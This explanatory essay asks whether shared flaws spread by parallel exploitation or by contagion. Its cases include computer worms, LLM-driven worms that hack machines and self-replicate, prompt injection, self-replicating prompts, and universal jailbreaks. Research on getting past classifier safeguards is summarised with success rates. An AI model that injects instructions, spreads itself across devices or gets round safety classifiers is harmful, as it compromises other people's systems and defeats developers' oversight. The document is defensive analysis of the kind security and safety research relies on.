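# Mass exploitation and self-spreading contagion as models for flaws shared by many AI systems

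## Two ways one flaw can reach many systems

Computers that run the same software have the same flaws, and so do AI products built on the same model. An attacker who finds such a flaw can exploit it in each system separately, or compromise one system so that it then compromises others. Attackers have used both methods against ordinary software for decades. It is less clear which to expect for AI systems, and the method affects how fast an attack can grow and what would stop it.

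Suppose that 100,000 systems share one flaw. An attacker who compromises them one by one, at 2,000 an hour, needs 50 hours. If the attacker instead compromises a single system, and the number of compromised systems then doubles every hour, the count passes 100,000 after about 17 hours. (This ignores the slowdown towards the end of a real outbreak, when more and more attempts land on systems that are already compromised.) After ten hours, the self-spreading attack has reached only about 1,000 systems, compared with 20,000 for the one-by-one attack, and it overtakes the one-by-one attack only in the fifteenth hour. An attacker with better tools, who reaches 50,000 systems an hour, needs only two hours. At this doubling rate, self-spreading saves time only for attackers who would otherwise compromise fewer than about 6,000 systems an hour.

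Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, likewise say that delivering malicious code from many machines at once is considerably faster if delivery time is the bottleneck. They add that defenders can't stop this kind of delivery by taking one source off the internet. A self-spreading program's speed depends partly on how it scans for victims. Code Red, which attacked web servers in 2001, took roughly 12 hours to compromise about 360,000 machines. Weaver and colleagues cite estimates that more sophisticated scanning could have cut that to two hours, and a scanner limited only by bandwidth to less than 15 minutes.

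### Three patterns

In *parallel exploitation*, the attacker or the attacker's tools trigger the flaw in each system directly, and the victims do not attack others. A fully automated script that tries every address on the internet overnight is still parallel exploitation, because every attempt comes from the attacker's side.

In *contagion* a compromised system itself passes on what compromises the next, without further action by the attacker. One such passage is a *hop*.

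In a *common-cause failure*, many systems fail together because they have the same defect, without any attacker or any transmission between them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how groups of AI systems that run on copies of one model can all fail on the same inputs at the same moment, which defeats the purpose of having several. If a checker is wrong in one case out of 20, for example, three checkers with independent errors will all be wrong in one case out of 8,000. Three copies with identical errors will all be wrong in one case out of 20, as often as a single checker.

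The patterns can look the same from the outside, because each produces many reports of trouble within a short time, but insurers have a financial reason to tell them apart. In *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022) call a risk "systematic" when common vulnerabilities hit many firms at once, and "systemic" when it comes from contagion between connected firms or from strategic interaction. (Their "systematic" covers both parallel exploitation and common-cause failure.) The two kinds need different mathematics. For systematic risk, they model incidents as arriving at each firm at a random rate that depends on factors common to all firms, such as the discovery of an exploit in widely used software. Once those factors are known, incidents at one firm don't help predict incidents at another. Under contagion they do, because an incident at one firm directly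 raises the chance of one at its neighbours, so the insurer needs a model of the network.

A burst of simultaneous failures is poor evidence of contagion, since a common factor produces bursts too. Evidence of contagion has to show something passing from one victim to the next.

### What contagion needs besides the flaw

A shared flaw makes systems susceptible without connecting them. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured susceptibility alone. Their measure is the size of the smallest set of altered inputs that together compromise a chosen fraction of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A low value means that the models share their weaknesses. In a pool of 20 models with a target of 85 per cent, the value is 0.05 if a single input breaks 17 models, and 0.85 if each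 of the 17 needs an input of its own.

In one experiment, they trained 20 varied classifiers of handwritten digits on labels from a single teacher model. The number of distinct attacks needed to reach 85 per cent fell substantially, but attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before. They also report lower estimates for pools of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus than for the pools those models came from. The usual tests attack one model at a time, so they can miss this change.

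Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write of defects that "propagated" from teacher to student, but there the student acquires a weakness during training. An attacker could make every classifier in the pool fail with one input, and this would still not be contagion, because the classifiers never send anything to one another and the attacker has to deliver every input.

For contagion, three further things have to be present:

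- a *propagation channel*, meaning a path by which one host's output becomes another host's input (a *host* is whatever unit can be compromised, such as a computer);
- output that actually carries the compromise, in a form that still works on arrival;
- a *reproduction number* above one, if the outbreak is to sustain itself.

The program that spread across the internet on 2 November 1988 had all of these. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) analyses it in detail. The internet then had over 60,000 computers. The program could infect only two families of them, Sun 3 and VAX machines running variants of Berkeley Unix, and it reached thousands. The network was the channel, and on each machine the program read files that listed other machines, some of which accepted logins from the first without a password. Its output was a short starter program, which ran on the new machine, connected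 back to the machine that had sent it, and fetched the rest. A machine had to be both susceptible and reachable to be infected, which excluded computers of other makes on the network and any VAX without a connection. Some sites disconnected themselves as a quarantine, but this also slowed the arrival of the instructions for stopping the program, which travelled over the same network.

The reproduction number is the average number of new hosts that one compromised host compromises. If the number is 0.5, 100 compromised hosts compromise 50 more, those compromise 25, and the outbreak ends after about 100 new hosts. If it is 1.5, the same 100 hosts compromise 150, those compromise 225, and the tenth round of spread alone adds more than 5,000. An outbreak can sustain itself when the number is above one, though it may still die out by chance while it is small.

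The number depends on the flaw, but also on how many others each host reaches, how many of those are susceptible, and how soon somebody cleans the host up. Outbreaks with the same number can spread at different speeds, because speed also depends on how long each hop takes. If each host compromises two others, the outbreak covers 100,000 hosts within a day when a hop takes an hour, but needs almost four months when a hop takes a week.

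Suppose researchers line up ten systems, each able to pass messages only to the next, and a compromise spreads down the whole line. This experiment would show that the channel works and that the compromise still spreads after repeated copying. It would not show a reproduction number above one, because each system can compromise at most one other.

### Whose action counts

Definitions of self-spreading software often include the phrase "without human action", which can mean either that the attacker does nothing more or that nobody does anything at all.

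The old distinction between worms and viruses depends partly on whether the program needs human action to spread. In 1996, the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University published a definition of worms as self-replicating programs that can "spread with no human intervention after they are started", whereas viruses usually need some action by a user. TechTarget's entry *computer worm* still uses that wording. Spafford instead defined a worm as a program that runs independently and sends working copies of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and can run only when somebody or something runs the host program. The two definitions mostly agree, but Spafford's includes, and CERT's excludes, a worm that mails itself to everyone in an address book and then waits for each recipient to open the attachment.

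Weaver and colleagues concede that the line "is not all that sharp", and they treat human involvement as a matter of degree. They list four ways in which malicious code can start on a new machine:

- A person runs it, usually after some deception. This is the slowest way.
- A person does something unrelated, such as logging in or restarting the computer, and the code starts as a side effect.
- A scheduled process starts it, for instance an automatic updater.
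- The code starts itself, by exploiting a service that is always on.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification behind the severity scores in most security bulletins, also rates how much an attack depends on "user interaction", and defines the user as a human "other than the attacker". The rating is "none" if the attacker can succeed alone, "passive" if the victim only does something ordinary, such as viewing a web page that somebody has tampered with, and "active" if the victim must take a specific, conscious step, such as dismissing a security warning.

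Given this separation, contagion is best understood as spread that needs no further action from the attacker, though a victim may have to act. Suppose a person opens a file as part of a normal working day, and the compromised system then places the malicious content in the next file. The compromise counts as spreading by itself because the attacker does nothing more. The victim's act still matters, because the compromise spreads only as fast as people open files and because the chain can break at that point. A chain in which the attacker picks each new victim and sends the file again would not count as contagion.

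A case is harder to classify when the attacker does nothing new but has left something running. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal AI assistants whose users exchange ordinary documents. In its main experiments, a compromised assistant sends each document it writes through a service that the attacker set up beforehand, and the service inserts a fresh copy of the malicious instructions. This is contagion, because the assistant has to remember the instructions and call the service, and the attacker takes no step at any hop. But the spread depends on one service. If somebody shuts it down or blocks access to it, the assistants have to reproduce the instructions from memory alone, and the copies degrade. The spread therefore lacks the protection that Weaver and colleagues saw in many independent sources.

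### Language models, agents and the attacks on them

A *language model* is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Developers train it further to answer questions and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Training produces a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, which are identical in every copy of a given version. Many products may run on the same version, so a weakness in its weights is present in all of them from the start.

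A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The person who types it is normally the attacker and receives the answer. If the same wording works in a thousand conversations, people have entered it a thousand times. People may copy the wording from forum to forum, but this does not involve a compromised model producing output that compromises another.

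In *prompt injection*, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. This works because applications built on language models receive both trusted instructions and untrusted content as text and cannot reliably separate the two. One page with hidden instructions can compromise a thousand assistants that read it, without the attack spreading from one assistant to another. If the instructions also make the model reproduce them in output that other models will read, they are a *self-replicating prompt*, and the attack can spread from model to model.

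Whether such output reaches anyone depends on what the model can do. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, and often to lasting memory, so that it can act as well as answer. A plain chat model writes to its user's screen, while an agent can send mail, edit a shared file or publish a piece of software, and each of these may be a channel to other agents. An agent with memory can pick up an instruction on Monday and repeat it in an unrelated document on Thursday. These channels can also connect agents from different organisations, so an organisation may be exposed even if it has vetted its own agents carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a tool to a public registry, where other organisations' agents find it and use it.

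One agent can affect others without compromising them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes this happening through prices. One agent's trades move the price, and the other agents read the price and react to it as designed. The effect passes between agents, so it is not common-cause failure, but it is also not contagion in the sense defined above. Defences that find and isolate compromised agents cannot stop it, because the receiving agents are not compromised.

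### The questions to put to each case

Four questions sort most cases.

1. *What is the host?* It may be a computer, an agent with its memory, a document or a model's weights. The choice can change the verdict. Two other analysts of the 1988 program, Eichin and Rochlis, called it a virus, and Spafford objected that their argument worked only if the whole internet, and not each machine, was the infected host.
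2. *Who delivers the trigger to the next host?* If it is always the attacker, or always the one page that the attacker planted, the case is parallel exploitation however many systems fall.
3. *Does a compromised host emit the trigger?* A host can leak every secret it holds and still put out nothing that would compromise another.
4. *What must a person do at each hop?* The answer may be nothing, a routine act such as opening a file, or a deliberate step against a warning.

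The answers are simple for the 1988 program. Each host was a single computer, an infected computer delivered the trigger, every infected computer tried to send it on, and no human had to act. Cases involving AI systems are seldom this clear. If an account shows only that many agents were compromised in the same week, and not where each got its instructions, both parallel exploitation and contagion remain possible.

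## Software flaws: MOVEit, BlueKeep, WannaCry and Shai-Hulud

In ordinary software, investigators can often trace the source of each victim's compromise. The four well-known cases in this section include examples of both parallel exploitation and contagion. One of them, BlueKeep, was a flaw that looked ideal for a worm but apparently never produced a large outbreak.

### One gang and many servers

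MOVEit Transfer is a Progress Software program that organisations use to exchange files. A criminal group known as CL0P began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it on 27 May 2023, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI warn organizations that CL0P ransomware group exploits MOVEit Transfer vulnerability*. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a web application expects ordinary text, and the database runs them. CL0P infected internet-facing MOVEit servers with its own malware and then stole data from the databases behind them, according to a notice from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, reprinted by the US defence information centre CSIAC. CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *#StopRansomware* (2023), on 7 June, eleven days after the attacks began.

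This was parallel exploitation. The gang compromised each server directly and stole its data, which could not compromise anyone else's server. An organisation that disconnected its MOVEit server protected its own files but did not protect other MOVEit customers. CISA and the FBI still expected widespread exploitation in both private and public networks, based on the gang's earlier campaigns and how quickly and easily it had exploited the flaw.

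### WannaCry spread, and BlueKeep could have

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. It struck on 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official British inquiry into the damage to the National Health Service (NHS). NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. that day. In the evening a security researcher activated a kill switch, and WannaCry stopped locking devices.

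WannaCry badly hit the NHS although nobody had aimed the attack at it, because an infected computer passed the worm to any vulnerable computer it could reach, whoever owned it. At least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts were affected, but this figure includes trusts that had switched systems off, so the worm may have infected fewer. The totals also don't show how fast the number of infected computers doubled.

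Two years after WannaCry, Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) announced a fix for a flaw in the Windows service that lets people operate a computer remotely. Security researchers called the flaw BlueKeep. An attacker could exploit it without a password or any action by a user. Microsoft therefore called it "wormable", meaning that future malware could use it to spread from one vulnerable computer to the next, as WannaCry had done. As of 14 May 2019, Microsoft had seen no exploitation.

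Microsoft took the danger seriously enough to write fixes for Windows XP and Server 2003, which it had stopped supporting years before. Later that month, its *A Reminder to Update Your Systems to Prevent a Worm* (2019) said the company was confident that a working exploit existed, and cited reports of nearly one million vulnerable computers connected directly to the internet.

Later in 2019, security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins found that attackers were exploiting BlueKeep to deliver malware, according to PCrisk's *The BlueKeep Saga*. But the feared worm "never fully came", according to Patch Day Alert's *BlueKeep*. These accounts fit parallel exploitation because attackers used the flaw without causing an outbreak like WannaCry, though both are secondary, so this conclusion is a little tentative.

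This doesn't show that Microsoft was wrong, because "wormable" describes only what a flaw would permit. Somebody still has to write a program that exploits the flaw, finds more targets and copies itself to them, and then release it. Somebody did this with WannaCry, even though a patch had been available for months.

### Spread through stolen publishing rights

The Shai-Hulud worm spread in September 2025 through npm, the largest public registry of JavaScript code, without needing a flaw of this kind. Developers publish reusable code there in packages, which other developers install in their own software. To publish a new version, a developer needs a credential, often a long string of characters stored on the developer's machine.

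The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces the campaign to the compromise of a single package, @ctrl/tinycolor. The spread then went through a cycle:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and the malware in it ran on the developer's machine.
2. The malware searched the machine for credentials, including those for GitHub (a site where developers store code) and for the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
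3. It sent these to the attacker and also uploaded them to a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud.
4. It logged in to npm as the developer, as NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) explains, and published infected versions of other packages that the developer could change.
5. Developers who installed those packages became the next victims.

This is contagion by the definition used here, because each victim's machine published the packages that infected the next, and the attacker didn't have to choose or contact anyone. A person usually had to install or update a package each time it spread, but developers do that routinely.

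For Shai-Hulud, the host is best taken to be a developer's machine together with its credentials, and the packages are the channel. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported over 500 compromised packages. The Singapore agency's alert of the same day, 23 September, reported over 180, so the two figures reflect different counts and can't be read as growth. Neither is a count of hosts. Twenty developers who each maintain 25 packages would be enough to produce 500 infected packages, so the worm could reach that total with far fewer than 500 hops between hosts.

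A patch would not have stopped Shai-Hulud, because npm was designed to accept new versions from anyone with a valid credential. According to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, the registry removed the infected packages and began requiring developers who publish from their own machines to confirm their identity by a second method. Malware that has stolen only the stored credential can't complete that second step, so it can't publish infected versions this way.

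New variants still appeared. One hit packages from Zapier, PostHog, Postman and other software companies, along with hundreds of supporting packages, according to BeyondMachines, which advised organisations to replace all their credentials. Another, known as "Mini Shai-Hulud", spread through package registries in the spring of 2026. Later that year, investigators found another version of it in over 400 packages, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reported. The right patch protects a computer from WannaCry permanently, but a developer who replaces a stolen credential can have the new one stolen in the same way. Credentials that expire quickly would limit the damage by giving a worm less time to use them.

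### What decided the pattern

| Case | What the victims had in common | Source of each new compromise | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit, 2023 | A flaw in one file-transfer product | The gang | Internet-facing servers, from 27 May |
| BlueKeep, 2019 | A flaw in older versions of Windows | Attackers delivering malware | Nearly 1 million computers exposed; number infected unclear |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A Windows flaw that already had a patch | Other infected computers | Over 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries |
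| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Stored credentials that were enough to publish on npm | Infected developers' accounts | Over 500 packages by 23 September |

Victims' ability to reach one another only partly explains why some of these attacks spread themselves and others didn't. Infected Windows computers could contact other Windows computers, and npm connects developers who don't know each other. But internet-facing MOVEit servers could also receive web requests from anywhere, presumably including other compromised MOVEit servers. CL0P therefore probably had some way to spread its attack from server to server, but didn't use it.

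Connections between victims matter most when the attacker can't reach the targets directly. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-013* (2019), from the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, recommends blocking the ports BlueKeep uses (numbered entry points for network traffic) at the edge of an organisation's network. This keeps out attacks from the internet, but a worm that gets in once, perhaps on an employee's laptop, can still spread to machines that no outsider could contact. So an attacker may have reason to write a worm even when attacking the exposed machines directly would be faster.

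The attacker's aim seems to explain MOVEit better. CL0P wanted data from organisations that used one specialised product, and it could attack their servers from its own machines. A worm would have added little, and it would have spread copies of a secret exploit across the internet, where defenders could find them. This is an inference from what the gang did, since CL0P's reasoning is not known. With ransomware like WannaCry, each additional locked computer is another possible payment, and the attacker doesn't need to know whose it is. Shai-Hulud's theft also enabled its spread, because it used the credentials it stole to publish the next infected package.

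An unreliable exploit hinders a worm more than it hinders a direct attacker. If an exploit works on one target in ten, an attacker who tries it on a million exposed computers still gets 100,000 of them. Suppose each computer infected by a worm can try the same exploit once on eight vulnerable computers before somebody cleans it up. The reproduction number is then 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. If the exploit works half the time, the reproduction number is four.

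It is hard to establish how far unreliability held BlueKeep back. Lack of knowledge can't have been the obstacle for long, because CERT-EU's advisory cites a July 2019 news report that somebody had posted on GitHub an explanation of how to exploit the flaw. Perhaps enough owners had installed the patch, or the people with a working exploit had no use for a worm.

### Worms that use a language model

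In 2026 several groups of researchers tested worms that contain a language model. The press calls these "AI worms", but that name also fits instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. In the worms described here, the model is the attacker's tool. It examines a target, works out how to break in and installs a copy of the worm. The flaws it exploits are in ordinary computers and devices, most of which run no AI.

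*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a worm at the University of Toronto, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines ran many versions of Linux and Windows and stood in for office servers, workstations and small connected devices. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each. Some were documented flaws, including the one WannaCry had exploited, and others were common mistakes such as default passwords. The worm used an unmodified, openly downloadable model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Additional software gave the model tools, a memory and reference material on known flaws. Each of the 15 runs started from one attacker machine and lasted seven days without human help.

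On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains had seven hops. Copies of the worm sometimes rewrote their own code, which made their logs unreliable, so the researchers also inspected the machines directly to confirm each result.

The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70.0 per cent, not the 73.8 per cent given in the preprint and repeated in press reports. The higher figure comes from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm identified. The preprint's other headline figure, replication to 61.8 per cent of the network, is correct.

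The machines in this network didn't all share one flaw, and the Toronto worm looked for whatever weakness each machine had. WannaCry, by contrast, could infect only computers with a particular hole, which one patch closed. The Toronto worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training data ended. The researchers planted such flaws, made public in April and May 2026, on three additional machines and gave the worm access to published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can change its method from host to host can therefore spread without a shared flaw.

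Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. About two thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code, such as code with syntax errors. But when one copy failed on a machine, another could attack it later with a different approach. The arithmetic above assumes a single attempt per target, so it underestimates the success of a worm that can retry.

The conditions, however, favoured the worm. Every machine had a weakness and could contact every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. Ordinary worms are fast because they grow exponentially, but this one grew roughly linearly at first, then slowed as the remaining machines proved harder to enter.

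The main runs also left out part of the threat that Guan and colleagues describe, in which the worm runs its language model on the processors of captured machines and the attacker pays nothing for each new victim. All copies in these runs used a shared pool of processors that the researchers supplied. The researchers tested the takeover of processors separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that the worm could spread more slowly if the attacker starts with a single machine able to run the model.

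The experiment clearly demonstrates contagion, with several hops and no action by the attacker after the start, but it doesn't provide a reproduction number for a real network. A run that ends with 20 infected machines averages just under one new infection per machine, because the 20 infections are divided among 21 machines, including the attacker's. Any completed outbreak in a small, closed network gives roughly this average, however fast it spread at first.

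In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) also had models break into deliberately vulnerable machines and install working copies of a model that could attack further targets.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a related study of cheap household devices on 12 October 2026. Many reports conflated its tests; the fullest account is Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In one test, the researchers connected 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a single language model across all of them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Nothing spread between the boxes. The test showed only that such hardware can run a model, very slowly. If breaking into one new device took 200 model calls of 500 tokens each,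 the 15 boxes would need about three days of continuous work.

To test spreading, Anthropic's researchers set up eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, rather than using real televisions, and placed an agent on one of them. They left open a port that developers use for testing and that required no password, so the agent hardly had to break in. With the model GLM-5.2 in control, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

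But GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Shutting down the server would have stopped the spread, much as the simulated assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* depended on one outside service. None of the other openly available models that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Small models could carry out individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

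In one test, copies of the agents inherited notes from earlier attacks, and their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic still expects such worms to spread slowly at first, with the number of infected devices doubling over days. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", the company wrote, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026). Anthropic also projected that small models could manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

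Scripps News reports that a network called Kimwolf has already hijacked more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android television boxes. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners often can't patch such devices and have to throw them away. Closing the open port in Anthropic's test would have kept out the agent and any conventional malware that used the same port. Retraining GLM-5.2 to refuse the task might have stopped that model, but it would have left all eight devices open to other attackers.

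## Universal jailbreaks of chat models

WannaCry and the Toronto worm exploited weaknesses in ordinary computers, whereas a jailbreak exploits a weakness in a language model or in the filters its provider has placed around it. Many jailbreaks use a wording that gets one forbidden answer but fails on the next question. A *universal* jailbreak is one pattern that works across many requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject area and produces detailed answers. It can be a fixed text, a recipe for rewriting each request, or a program that does the rewriting.

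A *transferable* jailbreak works across models, so someone can develop it against one and use it on another. A jailbreak can be universal without being transferable, or transferable without being universal. For example, one that gets a single company's model to answer every question about explosives is universal, but it may fail on other models. One that gets ten companies' models to answer the same single question is transferable but narrow. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring system for jailbreaks, rates the two properties separately, with up to three points out of ten for reuse across subjects and up to four for the number of companies and models affected.

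### Why models share the weakness

Copies of one model version have identical weights, so a given input has the same chance of succeeding against each of them. Results can still vary because models usually generate text partly at random, and a prompt that one copy refuses may work on the second try. Copies can also have different filters. In 2023, Anthropic's chat website appeared to screen prompts before passing them to its Claude 2 model, while software developers who connected to the model directly did not face this screening.

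Some jailbreaks work on several separately trained models, even though the models have different weights. The best-known demonstration is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote a program that searched for a string of text that made a model start to comply when added to a forbidden request. The program tested candidates on 25 requests and on up to four small, openly downloadable models at once, so it favoured strings that worked across requests and models. The researchers then tried the strings it found on commercial models whose weights they could not see, using 388 other requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

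| Model | Request alone | With one string | With any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column counts a request as successful if at least one string worked, so it measures what a persistent attacker can get. The middle column is the better guide to how far one input reaches, and it is a good deal lower. Later summaries tend to quote the higher figures. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), for instance, puts the transfer to Claude 1 and GPT-4 at over 45 per cent, which is the rate for several strings. (The PaLM 2 figures are also generous, because the researchers checked eight answers from that model and counted a success if any one complied.)

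Zou and colleagues suspected that the strings worked so often on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna, one of the open models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. But the strings also worked on models with no such link, and the researchers suggested that some transfer may be normal among models trained on similar text.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea on 20 open models from three families. They ran each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on every model. To measure how alike two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts, found which prompts each model represented internally as close neighbours, and calculated how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to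 be enough for sharing jailbreaks but not necessary.

Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training a student model on a teacher model's answers to harmless questions. After this training, jailbreaks developed on the student worked better on the teacher. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, and it agrees with what Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found in digit classifiers that had learned from one teacher. An attacker could therefore prepare a jailbreak on a private imitation of a commercial model without sending the commercial model any suspicious requests. How well this would work against today's leading products is uncertain, since the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters and none had separate filters.

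Leading developers also all build guardrails with the same basic techniques, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, which reports that Italian researchers got past the controls of 31 AI systems with one style of rewording. How thoroughly a company applies the techniques still matters a great deal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a test of the same attacks on four leading models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest models and none on the two strongest, so the four did not share the same flaws to the same degree.

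### Tests of current safeguards

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of whether a provider can block universal jailbreaks. Its main defence is a set of classifiers, smaller models that read the conversation and stop the answer if it looks dangerous. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

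The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the model without classifiers, though it added 23.7 per cent to the running cost. In automated tests, it blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four further universal jailbreaks of classifiers of this design, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Anthropic then built a classifier that judges each answer together with the question, and testers found one universal jailbreak after 100 hours. They found none in a two-stage version that needs less computation, but experts working outside the reward programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system has so far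 withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack, and it flags only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Since its predecessors were broken, this record suggests that a successful attack is now harder to find, not that none exists.

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and to 32.3 per cent with the other.

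The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers, has had more success than Anthropic's paid volunteers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, with answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public flaw in one system, but for another released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, AISI's Davies (2025) compared five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content.

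More capable models were barely harder to jailbreak. AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how much money and work companies put into their defences.

In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 processor-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI says it reproduced and countered the attacks the testers reported.

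There may be no permanent fix for jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make the model disregard them. The proof gives no method for finding that prompt, so the search could take ten minutes or ten years. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can spend.

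### Each conversation needs its own attack

For a chat model, the host is a single conversation. The jailbreak is part of the text the model reads in that conversation and doesn't change the model's weights. A new conversation, even one opened a second later with the same copy of the model, starts with the safeguards back in place, so the attacker has to enter the jailbreak again.

A jailbroken model's answer normally goes only to the attacker, and it contains the forbidden information but usually not the jailbreak text. Pasting the answer into another chat would therefore usually not expose the second model to the jailbreak. The reproduction number is zero, so this is parallel exploitation even when the same text works on every copy of a model and on several competitors' models.

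CL0P gained by attacking more MOVEit servers because each held different files, but somebody who wants forbidden instructions gains nothing by asking a thousand copies of one model the same question. Answers to more questions are useful, which is why Sharma and colleagues worry about universal jailbreaks. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs help with many separate steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use. Spammers and propagandists do want volume, but they can get it with a script that adds the jailbreak to every request, without needing victims to spread it.

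### When a jailbreak "goes viral"

People nevertheless speak of jailbreaks going viral, and the number of people who know one can grow as an epidemic does. Somebody posts a text that works, readers try it, and some of them post improved versions. On this view, jailbreaks are contagious and people are the hosts.

It is a fair description of the people, but the models play no part in the transmission. If a provider could shut down every jailbroken conversation as soon as it produced an answer, the jailbreak would still spread from forum to forum, because its readers need only the text. WannaCry would have stopped spreading if infected computers had gone offline that quickly. The jailbreak's readers have learned a technique without being compromised themselves, and they can choose whether to use it, much as hackers could when somebody posted an explanation of BlueKeep on GitHub.

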